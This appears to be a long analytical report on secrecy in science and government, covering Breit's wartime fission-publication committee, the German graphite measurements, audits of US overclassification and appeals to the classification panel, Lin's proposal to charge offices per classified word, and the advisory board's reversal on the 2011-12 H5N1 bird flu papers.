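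Journal editors who were unsure whether to print a paper sent it to Breit, directly or through Eisenhart. He usually posted copies to all the members, collected their views and told the editor the result. The committee let innocuous papers through and sent sensitive ones only to a limited number of researchers. Breit told editors that he expected to publish the sensitive papers eventually, with their original dates and a note of thanks to the authors. This assurance made it easier for authors to accept the delay, because they would keep their claim to have been first. The arrangement was voluntary, but within a year 237 journals were cooperating with the wider committee, according to the National Academies' *The Academy in World War II*.

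Breit later described the politics in an interview by Weart (1975), *Gregory Breit*. Some colleagues were sceptical at first. He named his subcommittee after isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium. The members had no official clearance and relied on trust. He left out Szilard, who had thought longest about fission secrecy, because some people were prejudiced against him.

The members understood the papers well, but all of them took part in the government's uranium work. None came from a field that secrecy would harm, and they had no particular reason to argue for release.

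The scheme also depended on somebody noticing that a paper was dangerous. On 15 June 1940, while Breit was still writing to editors, the *Physical Review* printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley. They had bombarded uranium with neutrons and found a new element, neptunium, which was the first step in the process Turner had predicted. They published because they had not seen the connection between neptunium and fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested, which helped Breit. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told him that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis". Within a few weeks Breit's committee controlled American publication on fission.

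The Germans did read the letter. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) reports that Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a close colleague of the physicist Werner Heisenberg, already had an idea about using a new element in a bomb, and that the letter corrected it. But Germany had no working cyclotron, the machine needed to make even tiny samples of such elements, and it never started a bomb programme. The committee existed to prevent disclosures like this letter, which seems to have done little harm.

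### The graphite measurements

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. The practical choices were graphite, which is a form of carbon, and heavy water, a rare form of water. Industry made graphite by the ton, but only one plant in the world, in Norway, produced heavy water on a large scale. The choice depended on how many neutrons carbon absorbs.

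In the spring of 1940 Anderson and Fermi found that graphite absorbs very few neutrons. Szilard suggested keeping the result secret, and Fermi lost his temper. This time Pegram took Szilard's side, and Fermi complied.

The following January, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg tested the purest graphite that German industry made in quantity. They measured how readily carbon nuclei absorb neutrons and got 7.5 millibarns, while Fermi's figure was 3.0. A German theorist had calculated that no chain reaction was possible above 7.8. Bothe's result had an uncertainty of plus or minus 1, so the true value could be on either side of that limit, and he concluded that graphite was unsuitable without enriched uranium. Germany relied on heavy water for the rest of the war and never had enough of it.

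For decades historians treated this as an error that secrecy had kept from being corrected. Weart thought that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor research, likewise attributes Germany's dependence on Norwegian heavy water to Bothe's error. Allied bombers and commandos repeatedly disrupted that supply. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, quoted in *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020), thought Bothe had measured correctly but that his graphite contained impurities in amounts too small to detect chemically.

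Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, go further and deny that a mistake decided the matter. They recalculated the wartime results with modern data and found that both sides had used the same wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons, which made their absorption figures wrong by about 20%. Fermi's absorption figure of 3.0 was close to the modern value of about 3.2 partly by luck, and the Americans got 4.9 when they repeated the measurement in 1942. Bothe's graphite really was unsuitable, because it contained more boron, which strongly absorbs neutrons, than any graphite Fermi considered.

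More importantly, the Germans discovered the problem themselves when Wilhelm Hanle of Göttingen reported boron in the graphite in April 1941. In February 1942, army reviewers acknowledged the impurity but judged it practically impossible to make purer carbon. Germany had lost its imports of American petroleum coke, the best raw material, and coke of every kind was scarce because the steel industry needed it. The army also wanted results that would matter in the current war.

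Popp and colleagues cite cost as another reason for choosing heavy water, since Germany had occupied Norway and did not pay for deliveries from occupied countries. A heavy-water reactor would also be more compact, which suited underground caverns and the navy's interest in submarines. They date the army's basic choice to May 1940, eight months before Bothe's test, but they also write that the choice rested on his measurement. These two claims conflict as written. If the May 1940 date is correct, Bothe's result confirmed a decision the army had already made.

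If Fermi had published in 1940, his paper would have supported Heisenberg's theoretical prediction of 3.0 and given Bothe reason to look for impurities. Hanle looked for them within three months of Bothe's test anyway. A stronger argument for secrecy is that the Germans might have tried harder if they had known graphite worked. American manufacturers also said at first that they could not control boron. They managed it after an unusually pure coke was found in Pennsylvania and the government gave the work its highest priority. But Germany had no such coke and little of any other kind to spare. Secrecy probably gained the Allies some months of German confusion, but it probably did not win them the race for a reactor, although older accounts say it did.

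Secrecy also harmed the Allies. According to Weart, French physicists who had escaped to England favoured heavy water, and the British followed them in treating carbon as an unlikely choice. Secrecy also let errors persist. In January 1941, within two weeks of each other, Fermi and Bothe burned graphite and found less impurity in the ash than they expected. Szilard in New York and Hanle in Germany each suspected that boron had escaped in the burning, but an expert at an American graphite company dismissed the idea, and Bothe ruled it out as well. In peacetime the two groups would have read each other's papers. The Allies kept their results secret partly to prevent such corrections, but this left their own figures wrong as well.

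Turner's paper may have been the more valuable secret. Popp and colleagues think that plutonium was Germany's only conceivable route to a bomb, and that it could have worked only if a determined programme had begun by about the middle of 1940. His paper would have pointed to that route at just the right time. The Germans got much of the hint from McMillan and Abelson anyway and did not act on it, so the gain from secrecy again looks modest in hindsight. Withholding was still a sound decision, because the physicists of 1940 could not have known this and had good reason to fear a German bomb, and because waiting did little more than delay recognition for most authors.

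### What the silence told Flerov

Before the German invasion, the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium occasionally splits without a neutron striking it. In 1942 Flerov, then a lieutenant in the Red Army, saw some recent foreign journals. *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*, a letter in *Physics Today*, says that he found no mention of fission in American, British or German physics journals. He inferred that scientists abroad were working on it in secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short biography, says that he urged the country to resume its research and build a bomb.

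Flerov had reported an important discovery, so he knew the journals should have contained foreign physicists' attempts to repeat or dispute it. Igor Golovin, an associate of the Soviet programme's leader, said in a recollection quoted on the bookseller Ptak's blog that the complete lack of an American response helped convince the Soviets that America was developing a bomb.

The letter's effect is less certain. The idea of a Soviet bomb predated it, since Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, had urged military work on atomic energy more than a year earlier. The authorities recalled Flerov from the front only in 1943, after Soviet intelligence had confirmed that the West had a nuclear project. The missing papers gave Soviet officials a reason to look harder, but they could learn much more from spies.

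The Americans had made little secret of their censorship. TIME reported that the National Academy of Sciences had announced "voluntary censorship" of scientific publications, that atom-smashing research at the University of California was now secret, and that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one. Such an announcement can steer competitors towards a subject, as Google found in 2026 with its quantum circuits. But quieter censorship would not have solved the problem. Smyth notes that war work soon absorbed most American physicists, so hardly any papers reached Breit's committee. To hide the gap in publications, the committee would have needed a steady supply of harmless fission papers, which physicists no longer had time to write.

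### From voluntary silence to law

Breit's arrangement was still nominally in force in June 1945, long after the Manhattan Project, the army's bomb programme, had added its own military secrecy. The press remained under a voluntary system. From 1943 onward, the wartime Office of Censorship asked periodicals not to print details about atomic energy.

The physicists largely kept their promise to publish. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) prints letters from the spring of 1946 in which John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, set out to release 18 withheld papers. Two of them, by Glenn Seaborg and colleagues, reported the discovery of plutonium and had been held since early 1941. Bernstein's *Secrets*, a review of Alex Wellerstein's history *Restricted Data*, opens with the plutonium papers as an early example of American nuclear secrecy.

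Tate gave Edward Condon, the president of the American Physical Society, a chance to stop publication. Condon agreed that more delay would do "actual harm" to research, but he worried about a "spy scare hysteria" and told Tate to consult Richard Tolman, who had led the Manhattan Project's work on declassification. Tolman answered that an article belonged to its author and that no law required the author or the editor to consult anyone, although a prudent man would. Many of the papers, including the two on plutonium, came out in the April issue. Tate thought that Smyth's official account, published the previous August, had already indicated everything in them. If he was right, withholding them for those last eight months was a small case of needless secrecy.

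Wellerstein's Physics Today article *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes a group in Philadelphia who wrote a book on fission from public sources and sent it to a publisher in early 1946. In the preface, they apologised for departing from normal scientific practice and hoped that this was "only a temporary result of abnormal post-war conditions". They soon ran into trouble because nobody was sure what the law allowed.

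Congress settled the question that summer with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a legal category called "restricted data". The category covered information about making atomic weapons, producing the material for them and using that material for power. Such information was secret from the start, whoever produced it, and stayed secret until a new government commission decided it was safe to release. The category still exists alongside the ordinary classification system.

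The act reversed what Tolman had told Tate months earlier. Under Breit's scheme, authors chose to delay publication and could expect their papers to appear eventually, and the end of the war was an obvious time for everyone to reconsider. The act set no such time, and papers now stayed secret unless officials released them.

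## What audits of US government secrecy found

The 1946 act covers only nuclear information. For most other American government secrets, presidents have set the rules by executive order since 1940, and under the current rules each secret has an expiry date. Officials made nearly 77 million decisions to classify information in the 2010 financial year, so auditors can check a sample of secrets. Auditors have more often checked whether officials followed the rules than whether the information needed to be secret.

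### How a document becomes secret

An original decision creates a new secret. *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability*, a Brennan Center report (Goitein and Shapiro, 2011), explains that only designated officials may make one, and that there were 2,378 of them in 2010. The official must judge that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to describe the damage but need not write the description down. The information must also fall into a listed category, such as weapons systems or intelligence sources. It is Confidential if disclosure is expected to cause damage, Secret if serious damage, and Top Secret if exceptionally grave damage. Under the executive order on classification, officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or embarrassment, and should leave it unclassified if they have significant doubt about the need to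 classify it.

A derivative decision classifies a new document because it contains information that is already secret. Someone who summarises a secret cable copies its marking, or looks the subject up in one of about 2,500 classification guides. More than 2.4 million people had access to secrets in 2009 and could in theory make derivative decisions. These outnumbered original decisions by 340 to 1. They are meant to be mechanical, but some guides are vague, such as a State Department guide that covers information that might "inflame emotions".

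The original classifier sets a date for release, usually within ten years and rarely more than 25 years away. Declassification is supposed to be automatic after 25 years, but agencies can exempt nine kinds of information. Reviews also slow release, because a 1998 law requires staff to search many old files page by page for nuclear secrets, and every agency whose information appears in a document reviews it separately. In 2011 the National Archives had a backlog of more than 400 million pages over 25 years old.

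### Estimates by insiders

People who have handled secrets often think many of them are unnecessary. Rodney McDaniel, a senior National Security Council official under President Reagan, estimated that only 10% of classification protected legitimate secrets. A senior Defense Department official under George W. Bush put overclassification at 50%. In 1970, a Pentagon task force thought the volume of secret scientific and technical information could fall by as much as 90%.

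These are judgements by experienced people, and they don't all measure the same thing. The people making them may also judge other people's secrets more harshly than their own. Herbert Lin, a technology policy expert at the National Research Council, suspects that many insiders believe overclassification is widespread but rare in their own office (*A Proposal to Reduce Government Overclassification of Information Related to National Security*, 2014).

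Absurd examples of classification are easy to find, but they don't show how common such mistakes are. The Navy kept a report on shark attacks secret until 1958, and in 2006 a diplomat classified a paragraph describing a typical wedding in Dagestan.

### The 2006 audit of withdrawn records

In December 2005 the researcher Matthew Aid raised concerns that historical records were disappearing from the open shelves of the National Archives. The Information Security Oversight Office, a small unit of the Archives that supervises classification, investigated. Its *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006) describes ten efforts, beginning in 1999, in which agencies and the Archives' own staff rechecked public records and withdrew at least 25,315 of them.

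The auditors sampled 1,353 of these records and compared them with the executive order and the agencies' guides. They called a withdrawal appropriate if at least some of the record clearly met the standard for secrecy. They called it inappropriate if none of it did, or if an agency had broken the rules on reclassifying released records. They called it questionable if they could not decide.

| Who withdrew the records | Withdrawn | Sampled | Appropriate | Questionable | Inappropriate |
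|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 17,702 | 403 | 74% | 18% | 8% |
| CIA, from State Department intelligence files | 3,147 | 427 | 50% | 18% | 32% |
| Kennedy Library staff | 816 | 251 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| CIA, after a researcher's copies appeared online | 254 | 138 | 78% | 9% | 13% |
| Federal Emergency Management Agency | 134 | 134 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| All sampled records | | 1,353 | 64% | 12% | 24% |

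William Leonard, the office's director, said that even trained classifiers with the latest guides "got it clearly right only 64% of the time", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Archive Audit Suggests Overclassification is Rampant*. That figure depends heavily on how the auditors chose the sample. The emergency agency's 134 records count as inappropriate only because the rules in 2002 banned reclassifying them, whatever they contained. The Air Force made 70% of the withdrawals but supplied only 30% of the sample. If each group is weighted by the number of records withdrawn, about 71% of withdrawals were appropriate, 17% questionable and 12% inappropriate.

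On the other hand, the test was lenient towards secrecy, because one sensitive name could justify withdrawing a whole record. In the online collection, about 45% of the records that passed did so only because they named a CIA official among their recipients. The auditors also relied on the CIA's guide, which they described as very broad.

The Kennedy Library's results show how much the standard matters. The auditors approved 98% of the withdrawals they sampled there, judging them by the guidance staff had at the time. But when the library sent 1,017 doubtful records to the agencies whose information they contained, the agencies ruled on 668 and found that 475 (71%) could be made public in full. The two sets of records differ, since staff had left some of the least sensitive ones on the shelves, but that explains only part of the gap. The staff had apparently followed their guidance correctly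 and still withdrawn many records that didn't need to be secret.

The CIA also withdrew records it knew were harmless. When it first reviewed the State Department files, it picked out certain records and proposed to fully withhold less than 1% of them and fully release 32%. It then withheld all the records it had picked out, along with a similar number of unclassified ones, so that nobody could tell which ones mattered. This was an attempt to avoid what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. The auditors thought withdrawing old records could itself draw attention to them, and some of the same information was still available in published volumes and a public CIA database.

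The audit is also evidence of the opposite mistake. Agencies or archivists had put most of the sampled records on open shelves even though they contained information that met the standard for secrecy. Some could have increased the risk to national security, according to the auditors, but others only named an official from the 1950s who was probably dead.

The audit covered records that agencies had picked out because they thought somebody had released them by mistake. Nearly all were over 25 years old, an age at which the standard for secrecy is stricter. The error rate for new documents could be higher or lower. The Federation of American Scientists, which campaigns against excessive secrecy, went too far in treating the audit as a snapshot of classification across the government.

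### Marking errors and needless secrets

Audits of newer documents found far more errors, but most were clerical. The DoD Inspector General's *DoD Evaluation of Over-Classification of National Security Information* (2013) examined 220 classified Defense Department documents and found discrepancies in 70% of them, including every email. About half of the documents had errors in the block that identifies who classified the document and on what authority. Only 23 documents, or about 10%, were misclassified or overclassified, and the report does not separate the two. One was a template, automatically marked Secret, that contained only a statement that there was nothing significant to report.

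A 70% rate of marking errors shows only that officials handle the paperwork badly, not that they keep needless secrets. A document may lack the classifier's name and still contain a war plan that ought to be secret. The paragraph about the Dagestani wedding would have been a needless secret even with perfect markings. Marking errors do matter, because it is hard to challenge a decision without knowing who made it.

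Other reviews also found marking errors more often than questionable classification decisions. GAO's *Managing Sensitive Information*, a 2006 report by Congress's audit office, covers 111 documents from five Pentagon offices. The auditors found marking errors in 83% and questioned the classification decision in 26%, but they had not chosen the documents at random. In a Justice Department audit, inspectors found 357 marking errors in 141 documents, according to Courthouse News. The department's Inspector General described only "several" documents in which officials had wrongly marked information as classified.

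Even the smaller figures measure whether officials followed the rules, and the rules may protect too much. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* criticises the inspectors for studying how officials classify information instead of the important question of what they classify and why. The inspectors' conclusions are also hard to reconcile with their definition of overclassification as marking information that does not meet the standard for secrecy. They found some overclassification but did not believe that it had prevented or delayed the release of anything that needed no protection.

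### What happens when outsiders decide

A better test is to have someone outside the agency reconsider the secret. Anyone can ask an agency to review a particular document and, if an appeal within the agency fails, go to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. Its members are senior officials from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives and the offices of the intelligence director and national security adviser. The CIA joins when its own information is at issue. Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017) explains that the panel decides by majority, so the other members can outvote an agency that wants to keep its secret. Only the president can overrule the panel.

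A presentation by the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, ISCAP (2019), reports that the panel had ruled on 3,168 documents since 1996. It released 32% in full and 43% in part, and upheld the agency's decision on the other 25%. The share released at least in part has varied. It was 83% in the panel's first three years, according to the Information Security Oversight Office, and 64% for the first 1,195 documents, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *ISCAP to Provide Increased Disclosure of Its Decisions*.

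The share of all government secrets that are needless may be lower than three quarters. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) reports that a core group of researchers and historians files most of the appeals, and they presumably choose cases they expect to win. Many of the documents are decades old, so keeping them secret may once have been justified. A partial release may also include very little of the document.

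But a selection effect also works in the other direction. Goitein and Shapiro report that between 1996 and 2010, agencies kept only 8% of the pages wholly secret when they first reviewed a public request. The panel therefore mostly sees what agencies were least willing to release, and it still overrules them, at least in part, most of the time. This is good evidence that agencies keep old secrets for too long when they judge their own cases, but it doesn't show how many of the tens of millions of new secrets each year are unnecessary.

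The panel is also slow. Its backlog grew from 221 appeals in 2010 to 1,286 in 2019. In the 2024 financial year it ruled on 14 appeals covering 33 documents, and released 20 of the documents in full and 6 in part. It closed another 44 appeals without a ruling. About 1,200 were still waiting. At 58 appeals a year, clearing them would take roughly 20 years even if nobody filed another. Unredacted adds that the panel's example has had little effect on how some agencies behave.

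### Why officials classify too much

Officials classify too much partly because they fear blame and face no penalty for needless secrecy. Goitein and Shapiro add several other motives. A secret marking makes a document seem important, and one general reportedly read only papers marked Top Secret. Officials also use secrecy to keep critics out. A former CIA official described moving an operation into a channel that an objecting colleague could not see. Officials can also use secrecy to hide wrongdoing. In 1947 an Atomic Energy Commission official ordered staff to classify documents about radiation experiments on people if the documents might turn public opinion against the government or lead to lawsuits.

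The formal penalties for overclassifying have grown. President Nixon's order made repeated abuse punishable by a reprimand, while the current one allows suspension or dismissal even for negligence. But Goitein and Shapiro knew of no one who had ever lost a job, or the authority to classify, for overclassifying. Agencies rarely look for offenders. When the oversight office visited 18 agencies in 2005, seven had no self-inspection programme and seven more had one that did not check any classified documents.

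People with access to a secret may formally challenge its classification. In 2010 they filed only 722 challenges, and 16% succeeded at least partly. If even a tenth of that year's classification decisions were wrong, they challenged about one in 10,000 of the mistakes.

The Pentagon inspectors' interviews support this account. More than 60% of the derivative classifiers they asked had seen similar information marked at different levels, and most of that group chose the higher level for their own documents. That choice makes sense if they expected blame only for marking too low.

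Goitein and Shapiro proposed requiring officials to explain each classification decision on a short electronic form, having inspectors check samples of each official's work, and penalising officials who repeatedly did badly. Staff could also challenge a marking anonymously and would receive a small cash award if they won.

### Lin's proposal to charge for secrecy

Lin thinks this analysis leaves out a simpler cause, which is that classifying a document costs the classifier nothing. The government pays for the guards, safes and background checks, so officials use secrecy as freely as people use anything free. He would give each office a budget for secrecy and charge it for every classified word:

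cost of a document = Σ (price per word at each level × number of words at that level)

Unclassified words are free. To set the other prices, Lin divides the $11.6 billion that the government spent on the classification system in 2013 by about 80 million decisions. This gives $145 per decision, or about $3.60 per word if a decision covers a 40-word paragraph. He uses this price for Secret material and ten times as much, $36, for Top Secret.

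A document with 4,000 unclassified words, 450 Secret words and 200 Top Secret words would cost an office 450 × $3.60 + 200 × $36 = $8,820. Halving the Top Secret passage would save $3,600. The office could spend whatever was left in its secrecy budget on other work, but would have to cover any overspending from other funds. In another version, an office would have to release old secrets before creating new ones, perhaps ten words for every new word.

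Lin answers the objection that the charge would change how people write by saying that this is its purpose. Writers could not avoid the charge by merging paragraphs, because the price depends on the number of words. Orders for an urgent operation could be free if the office declassified them within weeks or months. One reviewer worried that analysts would leave out explanations that colleagues with clearance needed. Lin accepts that this might sometimes happen, but thinks busy readers prefer short memos and that everyone gains when more information can circulate freely.

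A more serious problem is that the charge treats necessary and needless secrets alike. Lin concedes that a computer cannot tell them apart, so he would keep audits and reviews of the guides. The harm a secret does has little to do with its length, and an office could hide an illegal programme in one expensive sentence. An office that had run out of money might also leave a real secret unmarked. Lin sensibly suggests trying the scheme in a few offices first, perhaps with scores instead of money.

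### The case for caution

Officials also have good reasons to classify when in doubt, since a leak can get people killed and cannot be undone. Nextgov's *Pentagon's classification system lacks consistency, IG finds* (2022) reports a later inspector's warning that faulty classification guides can lead to too little secrecy as well as too much, and that the exposed information can help an enemy.

Another argument, often called the mosaic theory, is that pieces of information that are harmless alone can be dangerous in combination. For example, a fuel order, a cancelled holiday and a request for Arabic interpreters might each reveal nothing, but together they could show that a military unit is about to leave and where it is going. An official who checked each document separately would release all three.

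The 2006 audit provides some support for this. The Air Force began its huge review because earlier reviewers, including its own, had released records that revealed secret ways of gathering intelligence. The reviewers had not recognised the clues, partly because those methods were secret, so information had again gone unshared, this time leading to disclosure.

Almost any fact might be dangerous in combination with some other fact, so the argument could justify keeping everything secret. The argument is much stronger when an official can say which facts would combine and what they would reveal.

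Classifying too much can also make important secrets less safe. When agencies classify routine work, more people need clearances to do their jobs, which makes leaks more likely. Staff may also stop respecting classification markings. In 1956 a Pentagon committee compared this to Prohibition, when Americans ignored a law they thought unreasonable.

### Oversight in 2025 and 2026

The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) covers visits to only five agencies, four of which mainly used secrets that other agencies had created. Inspectors checked 161 documents and found errors in 34%, most often a missing list of sources. This is lower than the Pentagon's 70% in 2013, but the agencies are too different for the comparison to show progress. Inspectors also found faults in eight of the nine classification guides they read.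 At one agency, four officials had the power to create secrets, although none had made a classification decision in nearly 15 years.

Agencies are also testing artificial intelligence to speed up declassification. By June 2024 the State Department had used it to help review 450,000 diplomatic cables. Such tools could reduce the backlog, but if they follow the existing guides, they will also keep secret any information the guides protect unnecessarily.

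The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (May 2026) lists overclassification as a priority but gives no new estimate of how common it is. The board, which advises the president and Congress, wants the government to release two sets of records from the commission that investigated the 11 September 2001 attacks. One is a 7,000-word summary of intelligence about al-Qaeda and Afghanistan from the three years before the attacks. The other consists of 17 interview transcripts, including those of the president and vice president. Both were still secret, although the commission had wanted them made public.

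## The bird flu papers, 2011 to 2012

In November 2011 an American advisory board recommended that two journals cut the methods from two bird flu papers before publishing them. Four months later the board recommended publishing both. Several members later explained themselves to reporters or the Senate, and somebody leaked a dissenter's letter of complaint. These members disagree about why the board changed its mind.

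### What the two studies tested

H5N1 is a strain of influenza that began devastating flocks of birds in 1997. It rarely infects people and does not spread easily among them. But by early 2012, it had killed 339 (59%) of the 576 people whose infections the World Health Organization (WHO) had recorded since 2003. The true death rate would be lower if doctors had missed many mild cases, and experts disagreed about how many went unrecorded.

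Health officials feared that H5N1 bird flu would evolve to spread from person to person. In 2006 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, convened a panel that recommended studying how this might happen. The agency then funded two teams, one under Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and one under Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin. Both teams tested whether an altered virus could spread through the air between ferrets, the standard animal for studying how flu passes between people. Fouchier altered H5N1 itself, Kawaoka combined part of it with a milder flu virus, and both viruses spread between the ferrets.

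The result was a useful warning, because nobody had known whether H5N1 could adapt in this way. But someone might use the papers as instructions for a weapon, and more laboratories might take up the work, which would make an accidental escape more likely. Thomas Inglesby, who directed a biosecurity centre at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (*Biological Security*, 2012) that seasonal flu infects 10 to 20% of the world's population each year. He said a strain that spread as easily and killed 60% of those infected would put hundreds of millions of lives at risk, and one a hundred times less deadly would still threaten millions.

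### The board and who set its questions

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) grew out of the anthrax letters of 2001. After the attacks, a National Academies panel under the geneticist Gerald Fink listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved close scrutiny, such as those that would make a vaccine ineffective, and called for a national board. The board's first members took office in 2005, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. By 2011 it had 22 voting members, from biology, medicine, law and national security, and about two dozen non-voting members and advisers.

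The board could only advise, and neither it nor the government could legally stop *Science* and *Nature*, the journals that had the papers, from printing them. NIH staff ran the board, although NIH had paid for both studies and funded some of the members' research. The government also chose which questions the board considered. The acting chair, the microbiologist Paul Keim, told the senators that the board did only what it was asked: "we do whatever the Administration asks us to do."

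In 2007 the board had recommended checking risky projects at the earliest stage, but the government largely ignored this advice because scientists resisted extra procedures. The flu studies matched at least two of Fink's seven categories, but the panel that proposed such work had focused mainly on laboratory safety. The work caused alarm only in September 2011, when Fouchier presented finished results at a conference in Malta.

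### The advice to redact

On 12 October 2011 eight members of the board received the two manuscripts by courier, with instructions to destroy them afterward. The rest of the board soon joined the review. Over five and a half weeks they exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls. They could recommend full publication, redaction or no publication.

Keim testified that the vote against full publication was unanimous and that the vote for redaction was split. On 21 November the board advised the journals to print the conclusions and to give the methods and data only to approved scientists and health officials. It had never recommended any restriction before. Six years earlier it had supported full publication of two papers on recreating the 1918 influenza virus, a decision Keim later regretted making so quickly.

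Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, disliked redaction at first because he thought it would lead to more censorship. He changed his mind when the data and the experts' analysis convinced him that the work was too easy to repeat. Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher at the University of Minnesota, stressed that nobody could take the papers back once they were published.

The Department of Health and Human Services, to which NIH belongs, accepted the advice in December. But the plan depended on a system for vetting people and sending them the details, and none existed. According to Keim, the authors hated the idea, and so did the scientists who would not get the data. Government officials hated it because they could not work out how to do it. The members had spent weeks considering the danger of the papers, then chose a remedy without knowing whether anyone could carry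 it out.

### The meeting in Geneva

On 16 and 17 February 2012 the WHO held a closed meeting in Geneva, attended mostly by academic flu researchers. Fouchier and Kawaoka presented their work and argued that it would help health officials watch for dangerous mutations in wild viruses and develop vaccines. They also explained that their viruses did not necessarily kill ferrets, which some people had not realised. The meeting recommended publishing both papers in full.

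Most of those attending worked in the field that stood to gain from publication, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a more mixed group's would have been. But they had heard clarifications from the authors that the NSABB had not. At the end of February, Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute for infectious diseases, announced that the board would meet again.

### The reversal

The board met at NIH on 29 and 30 March. About 60 officials, administrators and non-voting members looked on. The voting members first spent two hours reading revised manuscripts, in which the authors described the benefits of the research and their safety measures in more detail. They then heard from the authors in person and questioned Fouchier for about two hours. They also heard unpublished evidence about how the virus was evolving in the wild, and intelligence officials gave them a classified briefing.

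NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) describes the board's formal task as saying whether the authors should communicate their results "and if so, to what extent". That wording left room for redaction. But the NIH director, Francis Collins, told the members that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up selective sharing quickly. In practice, they could choose only between full publication and none.

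All 18 members who voted supported publishing Kawaoka's paper, and 12 of them supported publishing Fouchier's, subject to some scientific clarifications. The majority concluded that Fouchier's virus did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air, and that nobody could quickly misuse the paper. They thought the findings might improve surveillance and feared that withholding them would damage international cooperation on flu. They added that Fouchier should leave out anything that would help someone make a virus with both properties.

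The six dissenters thought his paper already contained this information. They saw no sign that the altered virus was milder than its parent, which kills people. They also doubted the benefits, because existing surveillance could not detect such a virus before it spread and mutations selected in a laboratory might not be the ones that matter in nature. In April the Secretary of Health and Human Services accepted the board's advice.

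### How deadly the members thought the virus was

One explanation for the reversal is that members had been wrong about the virus. According to CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012), the editor of *Science* said that Fouchier's virus had killed ferrets only when researchers put very large doses directly into the windpipe, not when the animals caught it through the air. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board, said the original paper had led members to believe that the airborne infection was lethal too. If others had the same impression, they had good reason to lower their estimate of the harm.

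The correction offered limited reassurance because only seven ferrets had caught the virus through the air. If the virus killed one in five ferrets infected this way, all seven would still survive about 21% of the time (0.8^7). The experiment therefore made a very high death rate in ferrets unlikely but could not rule out a serious one. Inglesby pointed out that ordinary H5N1 also kills ferrets when researchers put it in the windpipe, so the comparison gave no evidence that the altered virus would be milder in people.

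Seven members spoke to *Science*'s news service in early March, after Fouchier's public correction, and nearly all said they were as worried as before. They cared more that a dangerous virus could now spread through the air between mammals. The microbiologist David Relman, who voted against publication, said he had seen no data showing that Fouchier's virus was less virulent than its parent.

The correction also does little to explain the vote on Kawaoka's paper. Kawaoka had announced in January that his virus killed none of the ferrets it infected, but the board probably already knew this in November, when it recommended redacting his paper too. He attributed the vote to a better explanation of the public health benefits. He told Butler and Ledford, in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, that his team had been able to show how few changes the wild virus needed.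 This argument could support either decision, since a change that arises easily in nature may also be easy for an attacker to copy.

### What outsiders could not check

In September 2011 *New Scientist* reported that Fouchier's virus had spread through the air to other ferrets and killed them. In January 2012 ABC News reported that all 40 ferrets had died. While the journals held the papers back, the researchers could not answer such reports by pointing to a published paper, and other scientists could not read the data on lethality and object. Secrecy probably let an error persist, as it had with the wartime graphite measurements.

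Confidentiality was probably only part of the problem. In *Science versus Spin*, the risk communication consultant Sandman (2012) lists what Fouchier said in public over eight months. He found no sign that Fouchier had disputed either report before February. In November Fouchier had called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Kawaoka, whose paper was under the same restrictions, corrected the record about his own virus in a short article in *Nature*, and Fouchier might have been able to do the same in one sentence.

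On 29 February, at a public meeting of microbiologists, Fouchier said that the virus spread poorly between ferrets and that those infected through the air did not become severely ill. He blamed misperceptions in the media. He later said that his Malta talk and his original manuscript had both made this clear, a claim that conflicts with Imperiale's account of the manuscript. Sandman suspects that Fouchier exaggerated the danger to attract interest and then played it down once it threatened publication. Reporters may also have confused the ferrets that died after direct dosing with those that caught the virus through the air. Comparing the original manuscript with the revised one could settle much of this, but the original remains confidential.

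Speaking to the Senate, Fauci called the belief that airborne infection was lethal a "public misunderstanding", but at least one expert who had read the confidential paper also believed that.

### The missing middle option

Another explanation is that the members still wanted redaction but could not have it. A member who ranked redaction first, full publication second and suppression last would have voted for redaction in November and full publication in March without changing their view of the danger. Keim and several other members said after the March meeting that publishing with restricted access to some of the data would still have been their first choice.

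This explanation fits both votes. Members who thought Kawaoka's paper only mildly dangerous had little reason to suppress it completely, and even Osterholm voted to publish it. The six dissenters on Fouchier's paper presumably preferred suppression to full publication. The explanation also fits the recommendations of the majority, who urged the government, in the same document that supported publication, to develop a secure way to share sensitive findings because they expected papers that would need one very soon.

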